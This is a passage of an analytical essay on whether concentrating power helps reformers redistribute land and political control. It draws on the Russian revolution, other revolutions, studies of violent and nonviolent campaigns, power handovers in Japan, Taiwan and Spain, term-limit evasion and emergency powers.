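where π is the chance that democracy comes, *R* is what he gains from holding office, *L*ᵣ is his own land and *L̄* is the average holding. Giving up one unit of his own land costs him 1 − π on average, before counting any effect on his survival. If democracy is 90% likely, he gives up only 0.1 units of expected income, because he would probably have lost the benefit of the land anyway. If it is 10% likely, he gives up 0.9. The rulers who redistribute most in this model are therefore the least secure, and a ruler whom nobody threatens redistributes little or nothing. This is awkward for the argument that reformers should first make themselves secure, although the model's ruler cares only about his own income and a sincere reformer might behave differently.

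The model also predicts that the ruler will share land unevenly among poor farmers, because unequal groups are less united against him. Where ownership is already very unequal, he may do better by giving land to the elite. Rulers can gain politically from redistribution, as in Zimbabwe, where the government carried out land reform from 2000 while a new opposition party was challenging it. Davies and colleagues found that in about 90% of the rural wards where more than a quarter of the land changed hands, support for the ruling party grew by more than the median between 2000 and 2018. Gratitude, fear of losing the land and intimidation could all produce this pattern. The state kept ownership of much of the land, and many of the new farmers held permits or leases.

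In cases like these, families gained land and often a better living, but the ruler could still influence whether they kept it. Even secure title would have given them control over their land but not over the government. In Taiwan, for example, the Nationalist government made tenants the owners of their fields in 1953, but they could not vote it out for more than 40 years. Albertus's findings therefore support the claim that concentrating power helps reformers redistribute assets, but they give little support to the idea that control will then be redistributed too.

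### Evidence that would decide the point

A better test would start with attempts at land reform, including those that opponents stopped before any land changed hands. Existing datasets count what governments did each year, so they largely miss reformers who never reached office. For each attempt, researchers would record who commanded the army, which courts or legislatures could block the reform, and what foreign powers did. Twenty years later, they would check who held the land and whether the recipients could sell it, sue the state over it, and vote against the government without putting their land at risk.

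Dealing with selection bias would require cases in which luck decided whether reformers gained control of the army, such as coups that narrowly succeeded or failed. If the lucky reformers redistributed more land but the recipients were no freer to oppose the government 20 years later, concentrating power would have helped redistribute only assets. If the recipients were also freer, critics of concentrated power would have to concede much more.

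## What revolutions did with the power they concentrated

In 1917 a revolutionary government in Russia gave peasants more land than Albertus counts for all of Latin America between 1930 and 2008. By the end of 1929 the same party was forcing them to give it up to collective farms. In between, it had closed or taken over every institution through which the peasants might have stopped it, each time giving reasons and turning down an alternative.

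### Russia, 1917 to 1929

The Bolsheviks overthrew the Provisional Government on 7 November 1917 and issued a land decree the next day. It abolished landlords' property without compensation and put their estates under local land committees and peasant soviets (elected councils). The encyclopedia entry *Decree on Land* reports that about 150 million hectares of fields, pasture and forest went to 25 million communal households. Peasants had been seizing estates for months, so the decree partly approved what they had already done. The Provisional Government had wanted them to wait for an elected Constituent Assembly. In *Report on Land*, Lenin blamed this delay for the revolt in the countryside.

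Lenin's own decree also left the final settlement to the Assembly. It included a peasant mandate, compiled from 242 local ones, that followed the programme of the Socialist-Revolutionaries (SRs), the largest peasant party. Lenin told the congress of soviets that it would not matter if the peasants gave the SRs a majority. The mandate banned buying, selling and leasing land, and left its distribution to democratically organised local bodies. A law of early 1918, reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Socializing the Land* (1918), kept these bans and favoured communes over individual farms. Peasants had asked for these terms, but the terms made a family's hold on its fields depend on who ran the local council.

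In its *Decree on Elections for the Constituent Assembly* (1917), Sovnarkom, the new government, kept to the election date that its predecessor had set. The SRs won about 40% of the vote and the Bolsheviks about 24%. The Assembly met on 18 January 1918 and sat for 13 hours before the soviets' Central Executive Committee dissolved it. In the draft of the dissolution decree, Lenin (1918) argued that the parties had drawn up their lists before the revolution, so voters could not choose between the SRs' right wing and the left wing that supported soviet rule. He added that only the soviets could overcome the propertied classes' resistance, and that the Assembly had refused to recognise the soviets' authority.

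The complaint about the lists was fair, because the SRs had split since drawing them up. But as Luxemburg pointed out later that year, that was a reason to hold a new election, and the Bolsheviks never held one. Few peasants fought for the Assembly, although the SR leadership appealed to them to do so. Its appeal, translated in Korolev Perevody's *Reactions to the dispersal of the Constituent Assembly, January 1918* (1918), said that people had elected deputies to guarantee them land and freedom, but most peasants already had the land by then. This fits the model of Davies and colleagues, in which people who have received land gain less from democracy.

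The Bolsheviks had also turned down a coalition. Siegelbaum recounts in *Destruction of the Non-Bolshevik Left* that the Left SRs, some Mensheviks (the Bolsheviks' Marxist rivals) and several members of the Bolshevik Central Committee proposed a government of all the socialist parties, but Lenin and the committee's majority refused. Five members resigned, saying the leadership was pursuing its policy "against the will of a large part of the proletariat and soldiers". In December Lenin gave the Left SRs three ministries, but they quit the government in March 1918 in protest at the peace treaty with Germany.

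The same allies had tried to limit the government's power over newspapers. According to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Bolshevik Debates on Censorship* (1917), they proposed that officials should need a tribunal's approval before punishing anyone. Trotsky defended the restrictions as an emergency measure, but Lenin defended them as a way to weaken the capitalists, a reason with no obvious end date.

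In the spring of 1918 the Bolsheviks began losing soviet elections. *Russian Labor and Bolshevik Power after October* (Rosenberg 1985) credits Roy Medvedev and Vladimir Brovkin with showing that Mensheviks and SRs won majorities in every provincial capital that voted. Higher soviet bodies annulled some of these victories. Rosenberg doubts that the workers' opposition was mainly political, since they were losing jobs and food and nothing had improved since October. He may be right about their motives, but a government that lets voters remove it has to accept defeat whether their reasons are economic or political.

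In June the leadership went further and had the All-Russian Central Executive Committee expel its Menshevik and Right SR members and urge local soviets to do the same (*Expulsion of Right Socialist Parties*, 1918). The committee accused both parties of organising armed attacks alongside tsarist generals and the Czechoslovak troops who had recently revolted in Russia. This was partly true, since SR deputies had just set up a rival government in Samara behind the Czechoslovak lines. But many members of both parties were still working within the soviets, and the Menshevik leadership opposed armed revolt. The government could have prosecuted the rebels and let the others keep their seats.

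Three days before the expulsion, a decree had created new village committees under the central food commissariat. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Committees of the Village Poor* (1918) shows that the decree barred "notorious kulaks", meaning richer peasants with surplus grain, from voting for the committees. Shubin's *From the Power of the Soviets to the Power of the Party* describes how independent, multiparty soviets became local units of a one-party state in 1917 and 1918.

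By the end of 1920 the main White, or anti-Bolshevik, armies had lost. On 28 February 1921 sailors at Kronstadt, a naval base near Petrograd, adopted 15 demands. *The Petropavlovsk Resolution* (1921), in the Marxists Internet Archive, called for new soviet elections by secret ballot, with free speech for workers, peasants, anarchists and left socialist parties. It also called for the release of socialist prisoners, an end to the squads that confiscated food, and full freedom for peasants to use their land as long as they hired nobody. The sailors wanted roughly the soviet democracy that Lenin had promised in 1917, and did not ask for the Constituent Assembly back. The government called the revolt a White plot, and the Red Army stormed the base in mid-March.

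While the fighting continued, a party congress banned factions. Its resolution, *On Party Unity* (1921, Marxists Internet Archive), dissolved every group within the party that had its own platform, including the Workers' Opposition, which had wanted trade unions to run industry. It also allowed the Central Committee to expel its own members by a two-thirds vote at an enlarged meeting. The congress argued that enemies surrounded the country and would exploit any division, and that Kronstadt showed they would even adopt pro-soviet slogans. It also promised to fight bureaucracy and extend democracy within the party, but members could no longer organise to hold it to that promise.

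The same congress replaced grain confiscation with a tax and let peasants sell what was left. This met one of Kronstadt's main economic demands but none of the political ones. Around the same time, without any formal decree, the government imprisoned or exiled the leading Mensheviks and SRs.

Peasants farmed their own plots for most of the 1920s. In the winter of 1927–28 they sold the state much less grain than it wanted, largely because it paid too little. Joseph Stalin, by then the party's dominant leader, said that kulaks were hoarding and that small farms could not feed a growing industrial workforce. Nikolai Bukharin proposed paying more for grain, building industry more slowly and persuading peasants to join cooperatives voluntarily. The party removed him from the Politburo, its highest body, in November 1929. In December Stalin announced the "liquidation of the kulaks as a class".

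During Soviet collectivisation, the police deported about 1.8 million people in 1930 and 1931, and by 1937 more than 90% of peasant households belonged to collective farms. The famine of 1932–33 killed more than five million people. Peasants resisted, and the police recorded more than 13,000 disturbances in 1930 alone, but no legal party, newspaper or elected council could take up their cause. In *Farm to Factory* (2003), the economic historian Robert Allen simulated Soviet growth without collectivisation and found that industry would have expanded almost as fast.

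Party leaders who might have resisted had also lost the means to do so. Levitsky and Way (2022) note in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* that after Lenin's incapacitation, Trotsky pledged loyalty to Stalin's ruling group even though it had excluded him. Fear of the Western powers deterred him and other dissidents from challenging Stalin when they might have won.

### France, China and Mexico

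France's Committee of Public Safety had a limited mandate, because the National Convention had to renew its powers every month. In June 1794, a new law denied defence counsel to people accused of political crimes. Later that month, a French victory at Fleurus ended the immediate danger of invasion, but executions in Paris continued to rise. In July, deputies who feared for their own lives arrested Robespierre and executed him the next day.

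The Convention had therefore taken back the power it had delegated, but only by killing the men who held it, and it did not pass that power on to the voters. It replaced the democratic constitution of 1793 with one that limited the vote to taxpayers, and reserved two-thirds of the seats in the next legislature for its own members. The new executive, the Directory, overturned many results it disliked in the elections of 1797 and 1798. Napoleon Bonaparte seized power in 1799. The redistribution of assets lasted longer. People who had bought confiscated church land kept it even after the monarchy returned, though wealthier buyers had got much of it at auction.

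China's Communists had already won their civil war when they passed a national land reform law in 1950. About 300 million peasants received some 47 million hectares, with title deeds. In 1955 Mao Zedong demanded rapid collectivisation, arguing that private farming was producing a new class of rich peasants and that industry needed more grain. Deng Zihui, the official in charge of rural policy, wanted to go more slowly. By the end of 1956 nearly 90% of households belonged to cooperatives that owned the land. Officials then merged these into huge communes, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. Families got plots back on contract from the late 1970s, but the land remained collectively owned and the party stayed in power.

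In 1919 the victors of the Mexican revolution killed Emiliano Zapata, the leader of the villagers who had pressed hardest for land. Between 1934 and 1940, President Lázaro Cárdenas distributed about 18 million hectares. Every president from then on left after a single term, which prevented personal dictatorship. But until 2000 each handed the office to another member of the ruling party, usually one he had chosen himself, so voters had little control.

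Mexican governments never took the land back on the Soviet or Chinese scale. One reason may be that the party still held elections and used land to win rural votes. Its leaders also had no plan to abolish family farming.

### Was war to blame?

Defenders of these revolutions argue that civil war and foreign attack, not the decision to concentrate power, turned them into dictatorships. Britain, France, Japan and the United States did back the White armies in Russia, and of the 20 revolutionary regimes that Levitsky and Way identify since 1900, 17 fought a civil or foreign war after taking power.

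In Russia, though, the timing fits the defence poorly. The Bolsheviks refused a coalition and closed the Assembly when fighting had begun only in parts of the south and foreign troops had not yet intervened on the Whites' side. They banned factions after the main White armies had lost, and collectivised agriculture eight years later. The expulsion of the Mensheviks and SRs in June 1918 fits best, but Siegelbaum points out that both parties were still sending delegates to national soviet congresses in 1920. They disappeared after the war.

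Defenders can reply that a war's effects outlast the fighting. In 1921 the Soviet government still faced peasant revolts and a ruined economy, and it had reason to fear another invasion. It also still had the secret police and large army it had built for the war. These conditions better explain why repression continued than why it increased.

The revolutionaries also helped cause the wars. In the Democracy Paradox podcast interview *Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way on the Durable Authoritarianism of Revolutionary Regimes* (2022), Way says leaders such as Lenin and Mao "lashed out at the entire capitalist world" and so created the armed opposition that later justified their rule. The Bolsheviks repudiated Russia's foreign debts, and Castro tried to spread revolution across Latin America against the advice of his Soviet patrons. Levitsky and Way think ideology explains this better than a desire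 for power, because a new government with a weak army takes a huge risk when it provokes strong neighbours.

If they are right, sincerity offers little protection, since the leaders who believed most strongly in their cause were also the most likely to provoke the wars that entrenched them. But their account partly supports the defenders, because much of what provoked opponents was the seizure of land and factories, which is what redistributors set out to do. A revolution that shared control from the first day might have faced the same enemies. Some of the provocation was avoidable, though, such as closing the Assembly, which gave the SRs a reason to take up arms.

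War does not always produce this result. During the American War of Independence, the rebel states kept electing their legislatures while a foreign army occupied parts of their territory. The states seized some loyalists' property but did not try to overturn the social order, so they probably had fewer enemies at home than the Bolsheviks did.

### Revolutions and strong states

Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* (1979) compares France, Russia and China in detail, with shorter comparisons to countries such as England, Prussia and Japan that avoided such revolutions. She examined how the old states broke down, how peasants revolted and what kind of state emerged, but had no statistical measure. In all three countries the new state was more centralised and bureaucratic than the old, and better able to mobilise ordinary people. More people took part in national life, but often as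 soldiers, workers or members of official organisations, with little say in what the government did.

Three successful revolutions in large agrarian empires cannot show what happens to revolutions in general. Levitsky and Way start from 355 autocracies since 1900. They count a regime as revolutionary if a mass movement from outside the state overthrew the old government by force and then tried to transform society. Their figures come from a statistical analysis with two colleagues, which *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky, Way and colleagues, 2020) reports in full.

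| Autocracies since 1900 | Revolutionary | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Share that lasted at least 30 years | 71% | 19% |
| Share that broke down each year, if the rate was constant | 1.1% | 5.4% |

The second row is calculated from the first. Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change Part II* gives average lifespans of nearly 40 years for revolutionary autocracies and 15 for the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for income, economic growth, oil wealth and type of regime.

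Levitsky and Way argue that war makes the revolutionary elite unite, build an army and police loyal to the party, and destroy rival organisations, which leaves few people able to defect, stage a coup or lead a mass protest. War can also destroy the regime before this happens, as it did in Hungary in 1919 and Cambodia in 1979. Regimes that compromise with their opponents tend to avoid war but are less durable. Bolivia's revolutionaries moderated their programme after 1952 and fell to a coup in 1964, yet peasants kept the land they had gained. The reform evidently did not need entrenched rulers to survive, though Bolivia also had American support.

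The list also gives a rough estimate of how often revolutionary winners share control. Only one of the 20 regimes, Nicaragua's, gave up power after losing an election within its first 20 years. Excluding the four regimes that military defeat destroyed within a few years, the rate is one in 16. In the simple model, the concentrated route needed a handover in about 26% of victories to beat the dispersed one. But because the researchers built their list from a database of autocracies, they would have missed any revolution that immediately produced a democracy. They argue that none could, since transforming a society by force takes more coercion than liberal democracy allows. That makes the result partly a matter of definition, and one in 20 may be too low.

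### Violent and nonviolent campaigns

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. They recorded whether each campaign was mainly violent, whether it achieved its aim, and whether the country was a democracy five years after it ended.

| Campaigns, 1900–2006 | Mainly nonviolent | Mainly violent |
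|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 53% | 26% |
| Democracy five years after a success | 57% | Under 6% |
| Democracy five years after a failure | About 35% | About 4% |

Multiplying the first two rows, as in the simple model, gives nonviolent campaigns about a 30% chance of winning and being followed by democracy, compared with less than 2% for violent ones. These figures count against both points in the case for concentrating power. Nonviolent campaigns won more often even though they need many willing participants, who can leave whenever they like.

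Violence is only a rough stand-in for concentrated power. Chenoweth and Stephan treat the Iranian revolution of 1979 as a nonviolent success, because mass demonstrations and strikes brought down the shah. Levitsky and Way list it as a violent social revolution, which also has some basis, because armed fighting decided the final days. The movement around Ayatollah Khomeini then built its own armed force and pushed its allies out of power. A peaceful uprising can still leave a small group in control if nobody else is organised when the old government falls.

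Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Chenoweth later reported that under 34% of them had succeeded since 2010, compared with 8% of violent ones. Governments may have learned to wait out demonstrations or divide the demonstrators.

Mark Beissinger's *The Revolutionary City* (2022) examines what happens after such movements win, drawing on 345 revolutionary episodes between 1900 and 2014. It focuses especially on "urban civic" revolutions, in which huge crowds fill a capital's central squares to remove a corrupt or repressive ruler. These crowds assemble quickly by uniting people who agree on little except that the ruler must go. Beissinger finds that these revolutions often bring greater political freedom but leave much of the old state in place. He also finds that the new governments tend to be divided and unstable and struggle to reduce corruption.

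In Ukraine's Orange Revolution of 2004, protesters prevented Viktor Yanukovych from taking the presidency after a fraudulent election. Their leaders quarrelled once in office, and he won the presidency in 2010. Beissinger found from survey data that most participants were only weakly committed to the revolution's democratic goals. An advocate of concentrated power could fairly say that this coalition was too loose to carry out a programme. But Ukrainians could vote its leaders out, whereas Russians could not vote out the Bolsheviks.

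### Whether coups lead to democracy

A coup concentrates power faster than a revolution and needs fewer people. In *Coups and Democracy* (2014), Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans found that few successful coups before 1991 were followed by a competitive election within five years, but most later ones were. They attribute the change to Western governments, which became more willing after the Cold War to withhold aid from officers who refused to hold elections. The countries most dependent on that aid held elections soonest.

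George Derpanopoulos and his co-authors reached a gloomier conclusion in *Are Coups Good for Democracy?* (2016), which looked only at coups against autocracies. Some led to democracy, but more often a new autocracy emerged, and the state became more violent towards its citizens.

The two findings are compatible, because an election can take place without a handover of power. Yahya Jammeh seized power in the Gambia in 1994, won a presidential election two years later and stayed until 2017. The study by Derpanopoulos and his co-authors uses the better measure of whether control was redistributed. Marinov and Goemans have better evidence on why officers allow a vote at all. The reason appears to be pressure from somebody who can still hurt them.

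### Separating method from circumstance

A movement's methods depend partly on the conditions it faces. People who can march without being shot have less reason to take up arms, and a country whose government tolerates marches may already have courts, parties and newspapers that help democracy survive. People who face massacres are more likely to form a secret, disciplined army. If few such movements later share power, the cause could be their method, the country they inherited or both.

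An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose method makes no difference, and democracy follows 60% of victories over mild regimes but only 10% of victories over harsh ones. If 80% of nonviolent victories but only 10% of violent ones are over mild regimes, democracy will follow 50% of nonviolent victories (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10) and 15% of violent ones (0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 10). Nonviolence would look more than three times as effective only because more of its victories were over mild regimes.

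The real gap is much larger, at 57% against less than 6%, a ratio of at least 9.5. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues worked out how strong a hidden cause must be to explain such a ratio by itself. For mild regimes to be that cause, facing one would have to make democracy at least 9.5 times as likely, and mild regimes would have to be at least 9.5 times as common among the nonviolent victories. A single difference between countries is unlikely to be that strong, but several combined might be. Many of the violent victors were Marxist-Leninists who never intended to hold multiparty elections, so their aims could also explain part of the gap.

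Democracy was also about nine times as common after failed nonviolent campaigns as after failed violent ones, although neither kind had put its leaders in power. Method may matter even in defeat, because failed movements can leave behind unions and parties that later win reforms. But a gap of similar size without a victory suggests that circumstances explain much of the difference.

As with land reform, cases decided by luck would provide better evidence. *Hit or Miss?* (Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, 2009) compares assassination attempts that killed a national leader with attempts that narrowly failed. When the leader was an autocrat, a move to democracy was about 13 percentage points more likely after a successful attempt than after a failed one. Who holds power therefore matters, as well as the circumstances. A similar study of revolutionary methods might compare movements that faced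 equally harsh governments but had different access to weapons, perhaps because a neighbouring state happened to open or close its border.

For each revolution, researchers could also date every attack on the new government and every court, party, newspaper or elected council that it closed. If the closures usually followed attacks and the government reversed them in peacetime, circumstances would be mostly to blame. The method would be mostly to blame if the closures usually came first and continued after the danger had passed, as they largely did in Russia.

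## When holders of concentrated power handed it over

Few revolutionary regimes have given up power, but other holders of great power have, including George Washington, the American occupiers of Japan, Taiwan's Nationalist Party and the heirs of Spain's dictator, Francisco Franco. These cases differ in how much power the holders had, who could have forced them to give it up, what they kept and what happened afterward.

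### Washington, 1783 and 1797

In December 1776, with the British threatening Philadelphia, Congress gave Washington special powers for six months. He could raise new regiments, take supplies from people who refused to sell them and arrest anyone who would not accept the new currency. Those powers lapsed, but he kept command of the army, which he held for eight years in all. His best opportunity to misuse that command came in March 1783, when an anonymous letter urged his unpaid officers not to disband until Congress met their demands. Washington called a meeting and talked them out of it. In December he returned his commission to Congress and went home to his plantation.

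Congress could not have forced Washington to resign, since it had no other army and could not pay the one it had. But he would have struggled to rule by force, because the thirteen states had their own legislatures, taxes and militias, and most of his soldiers had gone home months before he resigned. The officers' meeting in March is better evidence of his character than the resignation, because he still had an army to misuse then.

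Washington gave up less power in 1797, when he left the presidency after two terms. The Constitution did not then limit re-election, and every elector had voted for him twice, but Congress controlled the laws and the money.

Washington returned power to the people who had granted it, mostly the white men with property who elected the state legislatures. Nearly one in five inhabitants of the United States was a slave in 1790. His example therefore supports limited mandates, but it offers little evidence about reformers who want power to change who rules.

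### Japan, 1945–52

The Allied occupation of Japan is the best case for concentrating power first. From September 1945 General Douglas MacArthur could give orders to the Japanese government, and nobody in Japan could overrule him. His headquarters disbanded the armed forces and barred about 200,000 people from public life.

Japanese officials drafted a land reform in late 1945 that would have let a landlord keep about five hectares of rented land. MacArthur's headquarters thought this too weak, and parliament passed a stronger law in October 1946. The state bought all the rented land of absentee landlords. Landlords who lived in the village could keep only about one hectare of rented land, or four on the northern island of Hokkaido. Each village elected a committee of five tenants, three landlords and two owner-farmers to carry out the transfers.

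By 1950, about 1.9 million hectares, roughly a third of Japan's farmland, had changed hands. The share of farmland that tenants worked fell from about 46% to 10%. Landlords received a fixed price in bonds, and inflation soon destroyed most of the bonds' value.

The occupiers also redistributed political power. MacArthur's staff drafted a constitution in about a week in February 1946. The Japanese parliament amended and passed the draft, and it took effect in May 1947. The new constitution made parliament the highest organ of the state and gave women equal rights. The occupation ended in April 1952, though the United States kept military bases under a treaty and governed Okinawa until 1972. Conservatives won most elections for decades, but voters could remove them, and no later government gave the land back to the landlords.

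MacArthur was all-powerful only inside Japan. President Harry Truman could dismiss him, and did so in April 1951 over the war in Korea. The Allies had also promised in July 1945 to withdraw once Japan had a peaceful and responsible government. MacArthur therefore held a limited mandate, enforced by someone he could not control, which few reformers could arrange in their own country. He also had an institution to hand power to, because Japan had had an elected parliament since 1890.

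### Taiwan, 1986–2000

The Nationalist Party, founded by Sun Yat-sen, ruled Taiwan under martial law from 1949 to 1987. It banned new parties and tried civilians in military courts. Legislators elected on the Chinese mainland in the late 1940s kept their seats for more than 40 years. But from 1950 the party let people elect local officials, and its candidates usually won.

In September 1986 opposition politicians in Taiwan defied a ban on new parties and founded the Democratic Progressive Party. President Chiang Ching-kuo controlled the army and the police and could have arrested them, as his government had arrested opposition leaders after a demonstration in 1979. He let the new party operate and lifted martial law the following July. After he died in 1988, his successor, Lee Teng-hui, used student protests to press reform on reluctant members of his own party. Taiwan elected an entirely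 new legislature in 1992 and held its first direct presidential election in 1996, which Lee won with 54% of the vote.

Voters could have removed the Nationalists in the 1996 election but did not do so until 2000, when the opposition won the presidency. The political scientists Dan Slater and Joseph Wong argue that the party allowed democracy because it was strong enough to expect to win. It kept the presidency for almost 13 years after lifting martial law, and kept its large business holdings. A 1987 law prevented people convicted by military courts from appealing, which helped protect the officials responsible. Taiwan also depended on the United States for weapons, and members of the US Congress were pressing for reform.

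### Spain, 1975–78

When Franco died in November 1975, King Juan Carlos inherited command of the armed forces and much of the dictator's authority over the government. In July 1976 he appointed Adolfo Suárez, a minister from the dictatorship's official political movement, as prime minister. Suárez proposed replacing Franco's parliament with an elected one. The existing parliament approved this by 425 votes to 59, in effect abolishing itself, and 94% of those voting in a referendum agreed. Suárez then legalised the Communist Party, which angered the generals, and won the June 1977 election. Voters approved a new constitution in December 1978.

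Strikes and demonstrations made Spain's dictatorship harder to sustain, but the opposition could not have defeated the army. The army was the greater danger to reform. In February 1981 rebel officers held parliament at gunpoint, but the coup failed after the king ordered commanders to defend the constitution.

Juan Carlos of Spain kept his throne. An amnesty in October 1977 freed political prisoners and also shielded the dictatorship's officials from prosecution, and most of those officials kept their jobs. The king also had a warning in his brother-in-law, Constantine of Greece, who had lost his throne after at first accepting a military government. Suárez's party collapsed in the 1982 election, and the Socialists took office peacefully.

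### Testing the explanations

| Possible reason for the handover | Washington, 1783 | Japan | Taiwan | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A home or career elsewhere | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Safety after giving up power | Yes | Yes | Largely | Largely |
| Expected to do well in elections | Did not stand | Did not stand | Yes | Suárez did |
| Strong pressure from below | No | No | Some | Yes |
| Needed the support of people outside his control | Yes, the states | Yes, Washington | Yes, the United States | Partly, Western Europe |

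Having a home to return to made it easier for MacArthur's staff to leave Japan, but it cannot be necessary for giving up power, because Taiwan's leaders did so with nowhere else to go. It isn't sufficient either, because the Soviet government kept soldiers in Eastern Europe for more than 40 years even though they had homes to return to.

The expectation of winning helps explain why the Nationalists and Suárez allowed elections, but not why anyone accepts defeat. Burma's generals held an election in 1990 that they apparently expected to control, and when the opposition won about four-fifths of the seats, they ignored the result. By 2000 Taiwan's Nationalists would have found it harder to ignore a defeat, because they faced an established opposition, a free press and an army that had begun to distance itself from the party.

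Popular pressure probably affected the timing of the handovers in Taiwan and Spain. It played little part in Japan, where the occupiers could have stayed longer, and none in Washington's resignation.

Character is hard to test because people usually infer it from the handover itself. Chiang Ching-kuo had helped to run the secret police in the 1950s, and few people then would have expected him to become a reformer. MacArthur was famously reluctant to take orders, but his term in Japan ended anyway. Still, another person might have acted differently at the officers' meeting of 1783, when Chiang made his decision in 1986, or when the king gave his orders in 1981. Jones and Olken's study of assassinations also suggests that individual leaders matter.

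In all four cases, the holder had a fairly safe exit and needed the cooperation of somebody they did not control. Each country also had a legislature, party or local government ready to use the power the holder gave up. But a promise of safety creates its own commitment problem, because it can be broken later. Augusto Pinochet left Chile's presidency in 1990 with an amnesty in force and command of the army, and British police arrested him in London eight years later. Dictators who remember that arrest have less reason to trust a similar offer.

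These five handovers, two of them by Washington, took place in four countries and are famous because they succeeded. Rulers who refused to leave may often have had the same advantages.

### How often presidents leave on time

The dates when presidents' last permitted terms end provide a fairer sample, because they arrive whether or not the president is willing to go. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) identified 234 such dates in 106 countries from 2000 to 2018. It counted 60 attempts to get round the limit, 40 of which succeeded. The 60 attempts are 26% of the dates, although the paper describes the share as about one-third, and as about half outside the strongest democracies.

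| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Have judges reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

None of the 60 attempts to evade term limits simply ignored the constitution, and elected leaders made 46 of them. The study counts a president who leaves office but controls his successor as having evaded the limit, as Vladimir Putin did with Dmitry Medvedev in 2008. This is the right choice for studying handovers, since a new officeholder may have little power. But controlled successors are easy to overlook, so the true rate of evasion could be higher.

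All 16 attempts to abolish presidential term limits by amendment succeeded, but only four of the 15 attempts to add a term did. Versteeg and colleagues think the strongest presidents choose abolition, while weaker ones settle for an extra term. If so, presidents who already have the most power are the hardest to remove, which supports the critics of concentrating power.

Popular resistance stopped most of the failed attempts to evade presidential term limits. In Burkina Faso, for example, protesters set fire to the parliament building in 2014, and the president fled. Colombia's court was the only one to stop an attempt, when it prevented Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010. Niger's court tried and failed. Courts helped in 30% of the successful evasions, by reinterpreting the limit or approving another way around it. These counts may understate how much courts constrain presidents,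 though, because a president who expects judges to stop him may never try. A ruling against the president can also give protesters something to rally around.

Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that presidents are more likely to obey a term limit that lets them run again after a break. The break also gives rivals time to grow stronger. The lesson of Taiwan applies here to a single leader, who gives up power more readily if he might win it back. Such a limit can fail if the president controls his replacement, as in Russia, where Putin returned to the presidency in 2012.

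If half of the presidents outside the strongest democracies tried to stay and two-thirds of those who tried succeeded, about one in three overstayed. The rest left on time, a much better record than the revolutionary regimes'. In the simple model, raising the limited mandate's chance of a handover from 0.5 to 0.67 would raise its overall chance of redistributing control from 0.25 to about 0.33. But most of these presidents had never held the power to remake a country, and many handed over to an ally. A 0.67 chance of a handover is therefore probably too high for a reformer who has already defeated the courts, the army and the opposition.

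### Emergency powers

A state of emergency gives the executive extra powers to deal with a particular danger, and those powers are meant to lapse. About nine in ten modern constitutions provide for one. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2022), Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined 853 declarations and classed 115, or 13%, as unlawful. A government could break the rules by declaring an emergency without proper grounds, exceeding its powers or continuing past the time limit. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and emergencies that followed political turmoil were more often unlawful than those that followed natural disasters.

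Governments therefore seem to obey the rules most of the time. But a state of emergency can be lawful and still weaken democracy if the rules give the government broad powers. Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to decline in years with a state of emergency than in years without one.

This is a relative increase, so its practical size depends on how common decline is. If a democracy normally had a 2% annual risk of decline, a 75% increase would raise it to 3.5%, and most emergencies would still pass without a decline. Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), a summary by the same two researchers, reports 54 cases of substantial decline or breakdown. Of the democracies whose decline coincided with an emergency, 86% eventually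 collapsed.

After a failed coup in 2016, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, declared an emergency that let him issue decrees with the force of law. His government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. Most of those measures extended far beyond the soldiers who had taken part in the coup attempt.

The link does not prove that emergencies cause decline, because leaders declare them during unrest, which can itself damage a democracy, and a leader who already plans to weaken the courts may use an emergency to do so. The researchers adjusted for differences such as economic development and inequality, but they could not adjust for a leader's intentions. Their first edition, Lührmann and Rooney's *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), treated emergencies as a possible symptom of democratic decline as well as something that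 may speed it up. That edition put the increase at 59%, so the estimate also depends on choices in the analysis.

Counting formal declarations of emergency misses some rule by decree. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, India's government combined formal emergency measures with so many presidential orders that it was in effect ruling by decree without declaring it. A limited mandate that covers only declared emergencies would leave such a government free to use other powers for the same purpose.

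### Experiments on keeping control

Rulers often have obvious reasons to stay in power, such as money or fear of prison. Experiments can remove those reasons and test whether people still hold on to authority.

In *The Lure of Authority* (2013), Fehr, Herz and Wilkening had pairs of people choose one of 36 cards. One card, face up, paid each of them 10 points. Two of the face-down cards paid more, but one was better for the first player, the "principal", and the other for the second player, the "agent". The rest paid nothing. Each player could spend points on a search, and spending more raised the chance of learning what every card was worth. The principal started with the right to choose the card, but could give that right to the agent before the search. The players did this ten times, with a new random partner each time.

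In the version that most favoured giving up control, the principal earned 40 points from her own best card and 35 from the agent's. In theory, if she kept control, her search had a 45% chance of succeeding and the agent's had a 35% chance. If she gave it up, the agent would search harder because he could use what he found, and his chance would rise to 55%. Hers would fall to 25%, but she would save on search costs. Her expected earnings were 23.3 points if she kept control and 25.6 if she gave it up.

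In the versions where principals stood to earn more by giving up control, they did so only about 40% of the time. Poor predictions about the agents do not explain this, because most principals would have earned more by giving up control even if the agents had behaved as the principals expected.

Principals seem to have disliked being overruled. A principal who had found her best card and then watched the agent choose his own was less likely to give up control in the next round than one whose search had failed, even when both had earned the same amount. Principals also gave up control more often in a version of the experiment where they could never learn enough to be overruled, although they had less to gain from doing so.

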